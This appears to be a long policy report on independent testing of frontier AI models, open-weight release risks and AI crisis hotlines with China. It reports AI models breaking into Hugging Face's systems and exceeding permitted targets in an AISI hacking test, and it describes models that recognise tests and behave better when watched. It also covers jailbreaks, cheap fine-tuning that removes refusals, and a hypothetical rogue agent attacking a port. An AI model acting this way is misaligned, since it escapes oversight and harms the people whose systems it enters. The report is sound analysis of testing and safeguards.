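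METR's access has already led to a disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models were still below the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could reach this view because it had seen a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data, which a tester with only ten days and ordinary access to the model would hardly have been able to do.

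Readers cannot reproduce METR's reasoning about the pace of research because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. But METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions depend on trusting METR. This is much better than redacting evidence without telling readers, though still far less transparent than publishing it.

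Access is also of little use to a tester who doesn't know what to look for. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported.

### Apollo's complaint about OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, after details emerged of how the company's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, had already said in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI dictated the terms of an outside investigation of the incident and gave the investigators data from only one week.

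OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four "embedded" assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive the people who develop and use them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI. They would examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

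Outside assessors had less access than OpenAI's employees from the start. Apollo's staff could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance, and no assessor could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other staff.

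*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its terms with OpenAI. Unusually, if an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may also tell readers how the limits affected its conclusions.

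By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision publicly while the two were still talking.

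Chen left open the possibility of wider access later but did not say what Apollo would get. If Meinke is right about the scope, it is too narrow to answer Apollo's questions. Someone who examines one part of one model's training might learn whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but could not tell whether models had misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using them, which was one of Apollo's four subjects. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

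Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the limits the tester accepted. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is serious for anyone worried about AI helping to build its successor, since that work may involve models that are never released to the public.

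The main terms of these arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Time | What the tester sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | The model, its written reasoning and information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| METR inside Anthropic | Announced on 15 October, first results on 5 November | Internal data, tools and staff | Anthropic can redact some kinds of information |
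| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, their reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months planned | In dispute | OpenAI can request redactions; limits on what staff say |

The length of an assessment is evidently a poor guide to its depth. Apollo is due to spend four months at OpenAI but may see less of what it needs than METR saw at Anthropic before METR published its first results.

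### The British and American government testers

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on goodwill and on non-binding agreements, including memorandums that the British government signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The companies have reasons to cooperate, because AISI has skilled staff and, as part of a government, can work with classified knowledge about cyberattacks and weapons that a company may lack.

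OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, includes sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. The public therefore reads about the government's tests in a document that the developer wrote. AISI also publishes results itself. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the difficult hacking range that both models solved, came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. The date does not show when AISI did the work or what it had told OpenAI privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result influenced the launch.

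The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a computer, to learn how it worked, and then found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. An attacker who combined these with a trick that hijacked the AI could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

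That is a good argument for government testers, because they found flaws the developer had missed. It is also a warning against treating release as the deadline for testing, since the flaws had survived all the testing before release. CAISI also depends more on current politics than a private tester does. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in April 2026, criticised government testing in its headline, and the same issue reported a new director for the centre.

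### What is known about Chinese developers

Metreweli also addressed her request to Shanghai, but much less is public about outside testing there. No large Chinese developer has announced anything like METR's access at Anthropic. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 to help them defend software rather than to let an independent body judge the model.

Since 2023, China has generally required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them related to political content, discrimination and privacy. The system shows that Chinese companies can pass an official check before launching a model. But a model could pass such a check and still be very good at hacking, and most results are not public.

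Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so foreign governments can test those models without permission, but only after publication. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%.

Governments might be able to agree on testing methods through an international network of government testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network, which does not include China, finished its first guidance on good practice in July.

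### What the law requires

A law on testing can require a developer to test its own model, to let outsiders test it, or only to disclose what testing it did. Press reports often treat these requirements as the same.

| Jurisdiction | Must the developer test? | Must outsiders test? | What must the developer disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | No | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Not automatically | Technical documents and serious incidents, to regulators |
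| California | It must follow the safety plan it has published | No | Its plan, summaries of risk assessments, and how far outsiders took part |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | No | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| US federal law | No | No | Nothing comparable |

The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

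A voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act comes closer to what Metreweli wants. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception may become important, because only a few organisations can do this work well.

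California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. A developer that used none can lawfully say so, though this would be embarrassing for a company whose rivals can name four. New York's governor signed a stricter bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's.

Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some of the audits are to be independent, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,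 summed up one term as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord has had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four assessors as a way of keeping the same promise. But a voluntary promise to use an independent auditor does not settle how much the auditor will see, which Apollo and OpenAI are arguing about.

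Amodei wants Congress to settle this. The legislation he proposed in November would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. The power to block training goes furthest beyond Metreweli's request. An evaluator who finds a serious danger today can warn the developer, and sometimes the public, but if the developer did not act on the warning, someone with authority over the company would need the power to do so.

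### Is AISI's share really 0.004%?

To support her request, Metreweli said that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending. She gave no source, but the figure is roughly consistent with a January forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world would spend about $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026. AISI has given its funding as £66 million a year, which is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, or 0.0035% of Gartner's total.

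The meaning of that share is less clear, because most AI spending has nothing to do with testing. If the world doubled its spending on AI, AISI's share would fall by half, even if it had the same number of models to test. Britain could double AISI's budget and the share would still be less than 0.01%, which would sound just as alarming.

If 12 important models came out in a year and each needed ten people for three weeks, testing them would take 360 person-weeks, or eight full-time staff working 45 weeks a year. Even if the real need were ten times greater, AISI could afford it with £66 million, although that money also has to pay for research, computing and grants. Deep access like METR's at Anthropic takes far more time per company, and skilled testers can earn much more at the companies they test.

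The percentage supports the weaker claim that a government could pay for much more testing at a cost that would be small for the industry. But no budget would give AISI access to a company that refused to grant it.

### Delay, secrecy and capture

Developers worry that testing will slow them down while rivals move ahead. SecureBio's test took 18 days, and OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra came out 75 days before GPT-6.2 Astra. The test lasted about a quarter of that time, but OpenAI prepared the launch while it ran, so the delay was probably much shorter than 18 days. A deeper investigation that takes months can't fit between releases this close together. It would have to run continuously inside the company, which is one reason for embedding testers there.

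Delay can also harm people outside the company, since defenders have to wait for a model that could help them patch software. This is a fair objection to a long general wait, but giving vetted defenders access during testing would answer most of it.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason for caution. A tester with deep access learns things that a rival would pay for, and every extra copy of a model could be stolen. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have testers work on site with company equipment. Both companies also redact reports, and OpenAI wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short period for repairs is reasonable, and people who find software flaws usually accept one. Redactions are harder to judge, because the public cannot tell whether they hide a trade secret or an embarrassing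 fact. One remedy would be to give the full report to a government tester such as AISI, which could confirm that the redactions had not changed the conclusions.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a large company asks for rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. A compulsory test that cost $2 million, for example, would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that makes $10 billion a year, but 20% from one that makes $10 million. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a small company can also train or adapt a dangerous model. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine the thresholds closely, but it does not show that the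 tests are useless.

Testers can also become captured if they depend on the companies they judge. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but neither METR nor Transluce could do the work without the companies' permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several developers, openly describes this effect. METR had let companies drop out without publicity and objected to redactions only when they were fairly serious. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. These choices may have been sensible, but a body with a legal right of access would not have had to make them.

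OpenAI's assessors also vary in how independent they are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This kind of technical help is useful, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

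### Models that behave differently when tested

Modern AI models can often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how they increasingly do this and change their behaviour to suit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks it takes to be real, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the real rate.

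A model's suspicion that it is being tested has already prevented one test from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's safety document for that model, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its early tests, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without a lot more work. Declining was the honest response, as a less careful tester could have reported the early results as good news.

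Deeper access partly addresses this problem. Testers who can read a model's reasoning can count how often it mentions being tested. With access to the model's internal workings, they can look for signs that it has recognised a test without writing this down, and try to suppress that recognition to see whether the behaviour changes. They can also examine records of the model's real work inside the company, where nothing suggested a test, as Apollo had hoped to do at OpenAI. None of these methods is certain, since suppressing one signal may leave others in place.

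Tests can also miss dangers in a model that behaves the same way during testing as after release. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Testers would need about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. If the public then had 10 million conversations a day with the model, the harmful behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day. People also find uses for a model that no tester thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that good test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

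Testing carries some danger itself, because testers often have to remove a capable model's safeguards and give it tools. OpenAI has described a routine AISI hacking test, begun on 25 July, in which AISI switched off the safeguards and allowed access to the live internet. AISI told the models which systems were off limits, but some went beyond the permitted ones. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. It reported them to OpenAI on 3 August.

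A regulator would be unwise to treat a clean test as proof that a model is safe, because no test can prove that every safeguard will hold. A bad result is much more informative, since it can prove that a particular safeguard has failed, as SecureBio's test did. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the limits of testing are a reason to keep monitoring it after release and to give the tester the right to test it again.

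## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Metreweli's "one-way door" accurately describes open-weight release, because a developer can't change or recall a model's weights (its trained parameters) once people have downloaded them. How much that should worry governments depends on what the models can do. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models, nearly all Chinese, four to eight months behind the best closed models.

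### Why a fix doesn't reach existing copies

An open-weight model is a set of files that the developer uploads to a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone can copy them to a machine that never contacts the developer. The old copies keep working after the developer publishes a fix, and any altered versions that other people have built from them also keep working without the fix until someone rebuilds them.

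| What the developer can do after release | Model on its own servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes | No |
| Block dangerous answers with a classifier | Yes | Only if the person running the copy chooses to use one |
| Ban a user | Yes | No |
| Correct the model | For everyone at once | Only for people who switch to the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No, it can only delete its own upload |

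A downloaded copy keeps the model's own refusals, but they are easy to remove. A model learns to refuse during training, and someone who has the weights can train it further until it stops. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to a large open model from Meta for less than $200, as they reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful test requests.

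The largest open-weight models are too big for most home computers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 20 high-end AI chips. Many people will instead use it through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban its customers. But a state or a rich gang can buy or rent the chips, and smaller models are catching up. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

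If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer would have no more control over the stolen copy than over a published one.

### What 3 billion downloads means

The best-known Chinese families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Chinese models are also popular with people who pay to use hosted versions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight.

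Chinese companies publish weights partly because US export controls limit their supply of chips. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst explains that publishing lets outside hosts use their own computing power to run the models for customers the developers could not serve themselves.

Alibaba said in August that Qwen models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article carried by a Chinese trade body, calls the same figure cumulative. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report. If the six-month figure is right, other platforms must have supplied at least 950 million more. Either way, Qwen is far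 ahead of Google and Meta, for which Hugging Face counted 418 million and 227 million downloads.

Download counts do not measure how many people use a model, though. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only check a file's details. Hugging Face does not remove repeat requests by the same user. A company with 50 machines that each request a model once a day would add 18,250 downloads a year, while a company that downloaded the model once and copied it to 1,000 machines would add only one.

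The total also covers more than 460 Qwen models of very different sizes, so it doesn't show how many people have a powerful one. The number hardly matters to Metreweli's argument, because nobody could recall even 3,000 copies. It is more useful as a sign of how much depends on Qwen. Developers have made more than 300,000 altered versions of its models.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same as the new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert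 about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on that test, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, combines many tests into one score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 91% of the tasks that the weaker model solves half the time. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model comparable to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

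| Source | Open-weight model | What it tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models from January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The last row gives some reason for caution about Lambert's view that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, then GLM-5.3 matched a closed model from early 2026, before Mythos appeared.

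The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results partly fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, but only 41.7% on a private programming test, where Opus scored 60.7%. But it was also far behind on ExploitBench, a public test of building cyberattacks, so test difficulty probably explains some of the difference.

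The gap in ability can also grow even if the lag in months stays the same. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. If closed models in general are now doing the same, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months used to.

### Two Chinese models tested by governments

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. On ExploitBench the model scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks but had no openly malicious purpose.

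SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or sensitive biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are probably consistent, since the model's refusals seem to depend more on a stated bad purpose than on the task itself. That is weak protection, because an attacker can leave the purpose out. CAISI didn't remove the model's refusals by further training, so its results understate how easily someone could misuse the model.

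Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the technology site TechCrunch.

Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together while Moonshot still offered it only as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at building attacks, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times.

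Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. Moonshot published the weights on the planned date. The governments had tested the model before then but had no power to delay publication.

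### Why publish weights at all?

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or retire it without warning. Foreign users have another reason to run models themselves. The United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, as Rai notes, and a downloaded model would keep working under such a ban.

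Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. AISI's own Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for some of its safety research, so a ban on publishing them would hinder some of this work.

Open models also push prices down. They process 20% of the text that AI models handle but earn only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. By that measure, processing a given amount of text costs about a sixth as much on an open model as on a closed one. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI spent $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small charity could afford to check its software at the lower price, but criminals can make the same saving.

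Defenders can run open-weight models without asking anyone to lift a restriction. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's own defence supports Delangue, but the company has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital, and the slow pace of patching supports Papadatos.

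Companies on both sides of the debate over open weights have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM backed a letter supporting open weights in July (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*), and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has an international chief, Guillaume Princen, who says that open models carry more risk "by definition" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). Princen is right if he is comparing open and closed releases of the same model. But a weak open model can be much less dangerous than a strong closed one, so a sensible rule would depend on what the model can do.

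### Between open and closed

Staged release gives defenders some time before everyone has the weights. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and this restriction has no end date, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

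Two weeks is enough for a security partner to find some flaws, but most businesses need longer to install the patches. A delay also can't help with flaws discovered after it ends. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Testing an open model before publication is more useful if the tester also tries to make it more dangerous. This is a better test than checking how often the model refuses, because it accounts for what an attacker could do with the weights. In 2025, before deciding to publish its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that the retrained version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly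 better at biology than existing open models.

Even this kind of test can go out of date as training methods improve. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model used for GLM-5.2, and reported that the additional training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". If further training can surprise a model's own developer, outside testers are unlikely to foresee everything other people will do with the weights.

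Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models knew much less about such threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but performed as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, while safeguards added after training failed far sooner.

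That is the most encouraging result for open weights, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering will probably work less well against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good software and can improve by practising on code.

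Other researchers have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attacker's retraining could defeat two such methods. Separate filters are easier to build. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that screens text and images. It helps an honest company that hosts an open model, but a criminal would leave it out.

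AISI thinks combining methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. For a model with a proven and severely dangerous ability, the safest choice is to keep the weights private and give vetted users hosted access. This would mean losing some of the privacy and independence that make open models valuable, but the developer could still publish weaker models. But one company's restraint helps only until another publishes an equally capable model. DeepSeek released a new model four days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and Alibaba announced one three days after that.

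## Crisis hotlines with China

Britain can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but it can try to talk to Beijing about the risks. Metreweli's proposal covered hotlines, incident reporting, testing and human control. In the passage Lin quotes, Metreweli did not say which offices would be on the line, what would justify a call or how the two sides would connect.

The United States and China had already agreed, ten weeks earlier, to set up a channel for AI incidents. In several past crises, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts on older hotlines and got no answer, which suggests that installing a line is easier than getting a response on it.

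Britain already has some private ways to reach hostile governments. Earlier in the speech, Metreweli praised the "quiet channels" through which MI6 engages adversaries, who she said are often just as worried about how the world is changing. Such a channel can carry a sensitive message because few people know about it. But the same secrecy makes it a poor substitute for a hotline. A duty officer who sees a power network failing at 3 a.m. can't use a channel that depends on two particular people knowing each other.

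### What the first hotline needed

All later hotlines are modelled on the link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to build in June 1963 and opened that August. They built it because messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. One of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his replies read on Moscow radio to save time.

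The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Its designers preferred text because people mishear each other, speak hastily and later dispute what they said. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so that each leader could rely on translators he trusted.

The operators scrambled messages with one-time tapes, long strings of random characters that each country delivered through its embassy and never reused. The method was laborious, but its security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so the weaknesses that AI has found in public-key cryptography would not affect it. It also helped to prove who sent a message, which matters more now that AI can imitate a minister's voice and an official who gets an alarming call from Beijing can't trust it on the sound of the caller alone.

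Operators tested the link every hour, day and night, often with passages from literature. The tests revealed broken equipment and ensured that someone was always at each end.

The 1963 agreement let the leaders decide what counted as an emergency. A second agreement, in 1971, required each side to tell the other at once about an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Agreed rules like these make it easier to call, because an official who is following a rule is less likely to look weak or guilty.

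The person who answers also needs authority to speak. A junior officer who can only promise to pass on a message is still useful if it reaches a decision-maker within minutes. But if the officer needs a committee's permission even to acknowledge the call, the hotline may be slower than ordinary channels such as email.

### Why some calls go unanswered

American and Soviet leaders first made serious use of the Washington–Moscow link during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from carriers in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt or Syria. The message reduced the risk of such a mistake, though no one can measure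 whether it prevented one.

China and the United States have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. These lines have a much worse record. In April 2001, before the defence line existed, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, spent hours trying to get someone to take his calls. China held the crew for 11 days.

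China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the American defence secretary immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart. China refused, saying that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

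The equipment worked in 2023, so the refusal was deliberate. American officials tend to see a crisis line as a safety measure that both sides should use most when relations are worst. Chinese leaders have often withheld contact in response to behavior they object to. Silence also gives them time to agree on a position, which an officer in a party-controlled army can't safely improvise on the telephone. Some Chinese analysts have also argued that a reliable line would make American patrols near China's coast less risky and therefore more frequent.

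But China does not always refuse such calls. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, had intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and Li answered. China had an obvious interest in hearing that message, whereas in 2023 it expected a complaint or an explanation it did not want to accept.

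Regular use also makes a hotline more useful in a crisis. Indian and Pakistani military operations staff usually speak on theirs every week, even though their countries have fought several wars. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone attacks, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing about an hour and a half later. American pressure and the prospect of further losses probably mattered more than the hotline, but it meant that each side already knew whom to call.

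*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an AI emergency occurs. The same would be true of London and Beijing.

Beijing may also find an AI hotline more attractive than a military one. American patrols near Hainan are deliberate and China wants them to stop, whereas neither government wants an AI agent to escape its developer's control. Some of the best-documented accidents so far are American, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. China would have as much reason as Britain to want a warning about the next one.

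### An invented incident at a port

Consider a hypothetical case in which the cranes stop at a large British container port at 2.10 on a winter morning. An AI agent has entered the scheduling system and is changing instructions faster than staff can correct them. NCSC investigators find that the agent is running on rented servers in southern China and appears to use a Chinese open-weight model. The agent has also begun testing the defences of a regional power network.

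None of this shows who is responsible. The Chinese state could have launched the agent, but so could a criminal in another country who rented the servers with a stolen card. A Chinese company might have given the agent a harmless task that went wrong. A third government might have chosen Chinese servers and a Chinese model to cause a quarrel. Anyone can download the model, so its Chinese origin is almost no evidence of who launched the agent.

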